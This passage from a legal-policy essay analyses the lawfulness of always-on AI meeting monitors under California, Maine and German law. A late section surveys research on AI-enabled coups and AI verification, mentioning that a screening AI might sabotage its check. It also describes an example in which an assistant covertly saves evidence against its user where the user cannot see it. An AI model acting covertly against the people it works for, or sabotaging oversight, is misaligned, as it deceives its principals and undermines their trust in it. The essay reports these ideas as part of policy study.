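A few other workplaces resemble those where permanent recording is already required or allowed. A chemical plant might, for example, record sound in its control room, overwrite it every 25 hours, run no analysis on it, and let only an outside safety investigator listen, and only after a serious accident. The plant would have a strong reason to record, and it would record only a few people, all on duty. A European regulator might well accept this. In California, the plant would still need the consent of everyone in the room.

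Even then the plant could not copy the most valuable part of the cockpit rules, the limit on court-ordered disclosure. It can promise its operators in writing that nobody else will hear the recording, but if one of them is hurt and sues, the promise probably won't stop a court from ordering the company to hand the recording over. The FAA admitted in 1964 that it couldn't bind the courts on this, and it took an Act of Congress to bind them.

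## What the rules mean for an AI monitor that never switches off

No statute like the cockpit rules authorizes a private company to run a permanent monitor, so the company has to follow the ordinary law of every place where it operates. For example, a battery manufacturer might have offices in San Francisco, Munich and Portland, Maine. Competitors want its designs, and someone has already tried to join a supplier call by posing as the finance director. The company wants an AI agent in every meeting room and on every video call, all day, to catch impostors and leaks of secrets.

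Its security team is considering three designs:

- The hidden monitor uses concealed microphones and runs unannounced on every call. It streams the sound to a vendor that trains its models on it.
- The session monitor starts and stops with each scheduled meeting. A light in the room and a notice on every screen announce it, and the notice names the vendor and the purpose. The contract requires the vendor to delete the audio and bars any other use.
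- The local monitor runs all day on the company's own equipment. It holds ten seconds of sound at a time and sends out only alerts, such as "possible leak, room 4, 14:32". A sign on each door and a notice on each call announce it.

### What the monitor needs to know

Software for detecting impostors can check whether a voice is synthetic without identifying the speaker, but to check whether a caller really is the finance director, it has to compare the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. That comparison brings the data under Article 9 of the GDPR in Munich and requires written permission from callers in Illinois. Phoning the director back on a known number would catch most impostors without recording anyone, so the company would struggle to show in Munich that it needs the voiceprints.

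Leaks are harder to detect because they depend on who hears the words. Saying the name of an unreleased battery is ordinary work among the people who designed it, but it is a leak if an outsider is in the room. The monitor therefore has to know who is present and what each of them may hear, so even the local monitor can't work from sound alone.

### Three designs in three offices

The hidden monitor is unlawful in all three offices, with a small exception in Portland. In San Francisco it breaks section 632 of CIPA whenever people reasonably believe nobody is recording them. If 60 people there each attend three such meetings a day, and a court counts each recording of each person as a separate violation, damages grow by $4.5 million a week. On calls, a vendor that trains on the audio also counts as an outsider under both the extension test and the capability test.

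In Portland, recording a conversation isn't interception if one of the speakers authorized it beforehand (Maine Legislature, *§709. Definitions*). A meeting that the head of security attends might therefore meet this rule, although the vendor's training could cancel that consent under federal law if other judges follow the Otter ruling. Most meetings would have no such speaker, and the people in them could sue for damages and legal fees (Maine Legislature, *Recording & Surveillance of Private Conversations*, 2026). The company would also break the state's notice law, no matter who attended.

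Under the Maine Legislature's *§511. Violation of privacy*, it is also an offence to install a recording device in a "private place" without the consent of the people entitled to privacy there. The statute's examples are changing rooms and bathrooms, but the definition covers anywhere a person may reasonably expect to be safe from surveillance. Two colleagues who shut the door of a meeting room to discuss a diagnosis could argue that the room qualifies.

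In Munich, secretly recording private speech is a crime, and the company would also break the GDPR and bypass its works council. Germany also bans transmitting devices that look like ordinary objects and can secretly listen. In 2017 its network regulator used that ban against Cayla, a talking doll with a concealed microphone, so buying a microphone hidden in a fake smoke alarm would be risky.

The session monitor is in a much better legal position, because in California people who stay after a clear notice have usually consented. *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026) cites *Rojas v. HSBC* (2023), in which a mother sued over recorded personal calls from her daughter, who worked for the bank. She lost partly because the court found that she had impliedly consented. If the notice reaches everyone, the choice between the extension and capability tests hardly matters, since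 everyone has agreed to the vendor's involvement. Charfoos and colleagues advise companies to log consent and give people without an account a simple way to refuse, which in a meeting room probably means a switch on the wall.

Portland requires less, mainly the notices to staff and applicants that Maine's monitoring law prescribes.

In Munich the problem is that the monitor listens to every meeting. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate interest, but most meetings don't involve any, and stricter access to documents and calls would prevent many leaks with far less intrusion. The monitor might be lawful in design reviews with suppliers if the works council agrees, but almost certainly not in job interviews.

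The local monitor raises the same questions as the clinic's threat detector. In San Francisco, it is unclear whether ten seconds of stored sound is a recording, and a sign on the door doesn't notify someone on speakerphone. Maine's wiretap law also treats the speakers' identities, and even the existence of the conversation, as part of the conversation's contents. Federal law did the same until Congress narrowed the definition in 1986. In Portland, an alert could therefore record "contents" even if it included none of the speakers' words. One informed speaker would make that lawful, but two visitors waiting alone wouldn't have authorized anyone to listen.

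In Munich the short storage helps, but the device still has to analyse the meaning of everything people say to find leaks. A synthetic-voice check on calls from outside would have a much better chance of being lawful, because it has a narrow purpose and doesn't depend on what anyone says.

| Design | San Francisco | Portland | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, vendor reuses audio | Unlawful: nobody agreed | Unlawful: no notice, and usually no informed speaker | Unlawful: secret recording is a crime |
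| Announced, scheduled sessions, no reuse | Lawful if the notice reaches everyone | Lawful with advance and yearly notice | Unsettled for meetings about secrets; unlawful for all meetings, on the Bavarian authority's approach |
| Local, all day, alerts only | Unsettled: ten seconds may be a recording | Lawful while an informed employee is talking; unsettled for visitors alone | Unsettled for synthetic voices; probably unlawful for leaks, because it analyses all speech |

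### The hours between meetings

If a room is booked for five hours of a ten-hour day, leaving the monitor on all day doubles the time it covers. The extra five hours contain few of the meetings that justified the monitor and much of the private talk, such as gossip before the others arrive or a call to a doctor from the only quiet room in the building. In *Watkins*, the court told an employer not to monitor that kind of talk.

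If consent lasts for only one session, as the Spanish authority holds, it doesn't cover the gaps between meetings, so a permanent monitor can't rely on it. American courts are more willing to infer consent from a policy that someone signed years ago. This helps employers, but few people complaining about their manager will remember a form from their first week. Maine's yearly notice partly addresses this problem.

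Nobody can sign a policy on visitors' behalf. The company could ask guests to consent on a tablet at reception, but that would miss couriers who walk straight in, agency cleaners, and children in the background of a parent's video call. The simplest remedy is to keep the monitor off unless someone who knows about it is in the room, but then it no longer runs all the time.

### Lawyers, unions and works councils

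Telling people that they are being monitored makes the monitoring lawful in most of the United States, but it can also destroy legal privilege. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California employee had emailed her lawyer from a work computer after her employer warned staff that it might inspect their messages. The court held that the emails weren't privileged and compared them to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open. An employee who phones a lawyer from a monitored meeting room would be in a very similar position.

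The company's own lawyers are in a better position, because the privilege belongs to the company and the local monitor sends no conversations outside it. They would still be wise to hold sensitive conversations in a room without a microphone. The local monitor's alerts could also do damage. If an alert read "Possible leak, room 4" on the day that lawyers met a whistleblower there, the security team would learn something it should not know.

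Union organising needs the same kind of space. If every room has a monitor, staff can hardly discuss a union anywhere on the premises without risking an alert. Employers could make a spying complaint less likely by leaving break rooms and at least one bookable room unmonitored, and by keeping words like "union" and "pay" off the list of triggers. Germany is stricter, as its Works Constitution Act prohibits recording the works council's video meetings. The council, which has to approve the monitor, would therefore need a way to meet without it.

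### Secrecy and the list of triggers

A company can announce the monitor without publishing what triggers it. This matters because security teams fairly object that a spy who reads the notice will leak the designs elsewhere, and the monitor will catch only careless people. Notice laws in the United States don't require a list of trigger phrases, and the company can explain its purposes, as the GDPR requires, without giving one. In Munich the works council would want to see the list, and should, because that is the only way to check that "leaks" doesn't include complaints to journalists about safety.

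If the company suspects a particular person, it could rarely record their speech secretly in Munich, despite *López Ribalda*. In Portland the company needs one participant to agree, and the notice law there lacks the exception for investigations that Connecticut's law has.

### When the employer is the government

If the three offices belonged to public bodies, constitutional limits would also apply. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the US government, and the Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987) that it protects public employees at work. A public employer doesn't need a warrant for a search that is part of a misconduct investigation or ordinary supervision, but the search must be justified from the start and reasonable in scope.

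In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a Californian city read a police sergeant's pager messages, many of them personal, to find out whether its monthly limit on officers' pagers was too low. The Court assumed that he had a right to privacy in the messages but still ruled for the city, partly because it had read only two months of them and left out those he sent off duty. A permanent monitor has neither restriction. The Court raised a similar concern about police surveillance in *Berger v. New York* (1967), when it struck down a law that allowed two months of eavesdropping on a single showing of probable cause. It treated the eavesdropping as a series of searches without a fresh reason for each. A public employer that gives good notice can argue that its staff no longer expect privacy. Courts have often accepted this argument for computers, but it is harder to accept for every word spoken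 in a building.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover public employers, but the First Amendment protects their staff's right to join a union, as do state laws in California and Maine. The newer monitoring laws also cover public employers. California's AB 1883 applies to the state government, the University of California and every city, and Maine's notice law applies to the state and its political subdivisions, as Verrill points out. Stored transcripts might also become public records that journalists can request. In Germany, a public authority can't use legitimate interests as a legal basis for its official tasks, so it would need a statute that permits the listening.

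### Monitors for executives, officials and AI developers

An always-on AI monitor might be most valuable where the people in charge can do the most harm. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and identifies leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. A monitor in their meetings might catch a plot early. But Forethought's proposed remedies focus more on the AI systems than on the conversations of the people who run them. They include audits for secret loyalties, disclosure of how developers use their computing power, and safeguards "robust against senior executives".

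*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closer to a permanent monitor. It considers how an international agreement could enforce limits on research. Organisations doing risky work would declare themselves, and an AI would screen all their code, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. The AI would report only suspected breaches to the verification authorities, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. This is essentially the local monitor applied to text. The paper acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to confirm that the screening happens every time, and that staff might trick the AI or the AI might sabotage the check.

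Other proposals depend on people coming forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours interviews and whistleblower programmes, and says a mutually trusted AI inspector would be useful but needs better technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists people likely to know about a secret project, including the officials who ordered it, data centre builders and finance staff. It warns that rewards for whistleblowers could encourage false accusations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends protected channels for dissent and a board of technical experts, authorised by Congress to block key decisions such as training a new model.

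*AIs as Whistleblowers* comes closest of the proposals to recording people. In one example, a user at an AI lab has asked an assistant to leave a failed safety test out of an incident report and to soften a public document about dangerous behaviour. The assistant continues with legitimate work without mentioning those requests, and saves the evidence where whistleblowing reviewers can see it but the user can't.

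None of these is a plan for recording conversations, and there seems to be no published proposal for a permanent microphone on executives, officials or AI developers that addresses wiretap, labour and data protection law. This is a serious gap if anyone intends to build one, because the legal obstacles differ from proposal to proposal. An assistant that saves what employees type to it is mostly outside wiretap law, since they know their words go to the system. It would still require notice in Portland, and in Munich its secret notes about a named person would need a justification like the one for covert surveillance. If the same assistant sat in on meetings, it would hear people who had never addressed it, and the law would treat it much like the hidden monitor.

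Consent is a better basis for monitoring a chief executive than a junior employee, because the executive can refuse. But the executive can consent only for themselves, and everyone else who comes into the office also needs to know about the monitoring. An executive who is planning something terrible can also avoid the monitor by leaving the office.

It also matters who holds the recordings. From 1971, Richard Nixon had voice-activated recorders in the Oval Office that only a few aides knew about. The recordings became evidence against him after a Senate committee learned of the system and the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over tapes. By then, eighteen and a half minutes of one tape were missing. A monitor meant to restrain powerful people therefore needs an outside custodian, like the NTSB for cockpit recorders.

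If US law made such monitors compulsory, the Fourth Amendment would apply even at private companies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests of railway crews under federal rules as government searches. It allowed them without a warrant because safety was at stake and the industry was already heavily regulated. The government could make a similar safety argument for monitoring AI developers, but they have been less regulated than railways, and a record of everything people say reveals far more than a blood test.

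Human inspectors would avoid some of these problems because wiretap laws cover listening with devices. Maine's expressly excludes a person who is close enough to hear without one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the US practice, since 1978, of stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants. An inspector can't attend every meeting, but staff might tolerate one for that reason.

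### The case that the law blocks useful monitors

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. A program that recognised synthetic voices might have prevented the payment, with very little loss of privacy for honest callers. Yet California law would bar a company from secretly recording a suspicious caller to run such a check, because everyone on the call, including the impostor, would have to agree. The state's exceptions for gathering evidence of crimes don't extend to fraud.

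California's damages are also no lower for a carefully designed monitor. If a court decides that ten seconds of stored sound is a recording, the company faces the same $5,000 per violation for the local monitor as for a permanent archive. Companies may conclude that they might as well keep everything, or that they should do without protection. This argument is convincing for impostor checks on outside calls but weaker for leak detection across a whole office, where false alarms would probably far outnumber real leaks.

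The boldest reform on this side was the first version of California's SB 690. It would have exempted any "commercial business purpose," using a definition from the state's consumer privacy law. That definition includes ensuring security, as long as the use is necessary and proportionate, and improving a company's own products. The exemption could therefore have protected both the local monitor and a vendor that trained on the calls. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supporters argued that consent achieves little because most people click "I agree" without thinking.

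Legislators refused to go that far, but Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report that the governor's signing letter asked them to revisit other parts of CIPA, which the three take to mean section 631. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* describes the request as being about website tracking, so it may not help AI listeners. The state could help the battery company more with a narrower change that adds fraud to its exceptions and specifies that a device doesn't record if it deletes sound within seconds and doesn't send the words to anyone.

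### The case that the law is too weak to stop harmful ones

Portland best supports the opposite complaint, that the rules allow too much. With a sign on the door and a policy that staff have signed, the company could drop its careful designs, record every word in every room, keep the recordings indefinitely and have software rank employees by what they say. It would mostly satisfy the wiretap laws once someone in each conversation had agreed. Forgetting the yearly notice would risk only a small fine, and the Department of Labor has to enforce Maine's surveillance law within its existing resources, according to Storey's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*.

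California and Munich have stronger rules, but enforcing them depends on someone discovering the recording. The hidden monitor is the worst of the three designs and the least likely to produce a lawsuit, because the people it records have no reason to suspect it. The Assembly committee also notes that harm from a privacy violation often comes long after it, so requiring proof of harm weakens any remedy. Federal courts require proof of concrete injury.

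Privacy and labour groups have a longer list of reforms, including restoring what legislators cut from AB 1883, especially workers' right to sue, and adopting the presumption against intrusive monitoring that Abruzzo proposed at the National Labor Relations Board. Opponents of the first SB 690 also complained that general notices hide who receives the data. The committee quoted a colleague's analysis that a notice naming the company would get far more attention, and the same is surely true of a sign on a meeting room. Another California bill, SB 923, would make businesses delete personal information on request even if they got it from someone else. That could help a guest whose words reached a vendor through the host's account.

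Distrust of the business side's motives makes a compromise harder. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law*, reports that the change to CIPA, promoted as relief for small firms, also shields large technology companies from lawsuits. Each side would get something it wants from a law that permitted only the local monitor, required a fixed list of triggers and an outside inspector, and barred employers from using alerts to discipline anyone for matters other than the threat that triggered them. No legislature covered here has proposed such a law.

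Cities could act sooner, because AB 1883 expressly allows local rules that protect employees at least as much as it does. San Francisco, which in 2019 barred its own agencies from using facial recognition, could require every workplace to have a room without a microphone.
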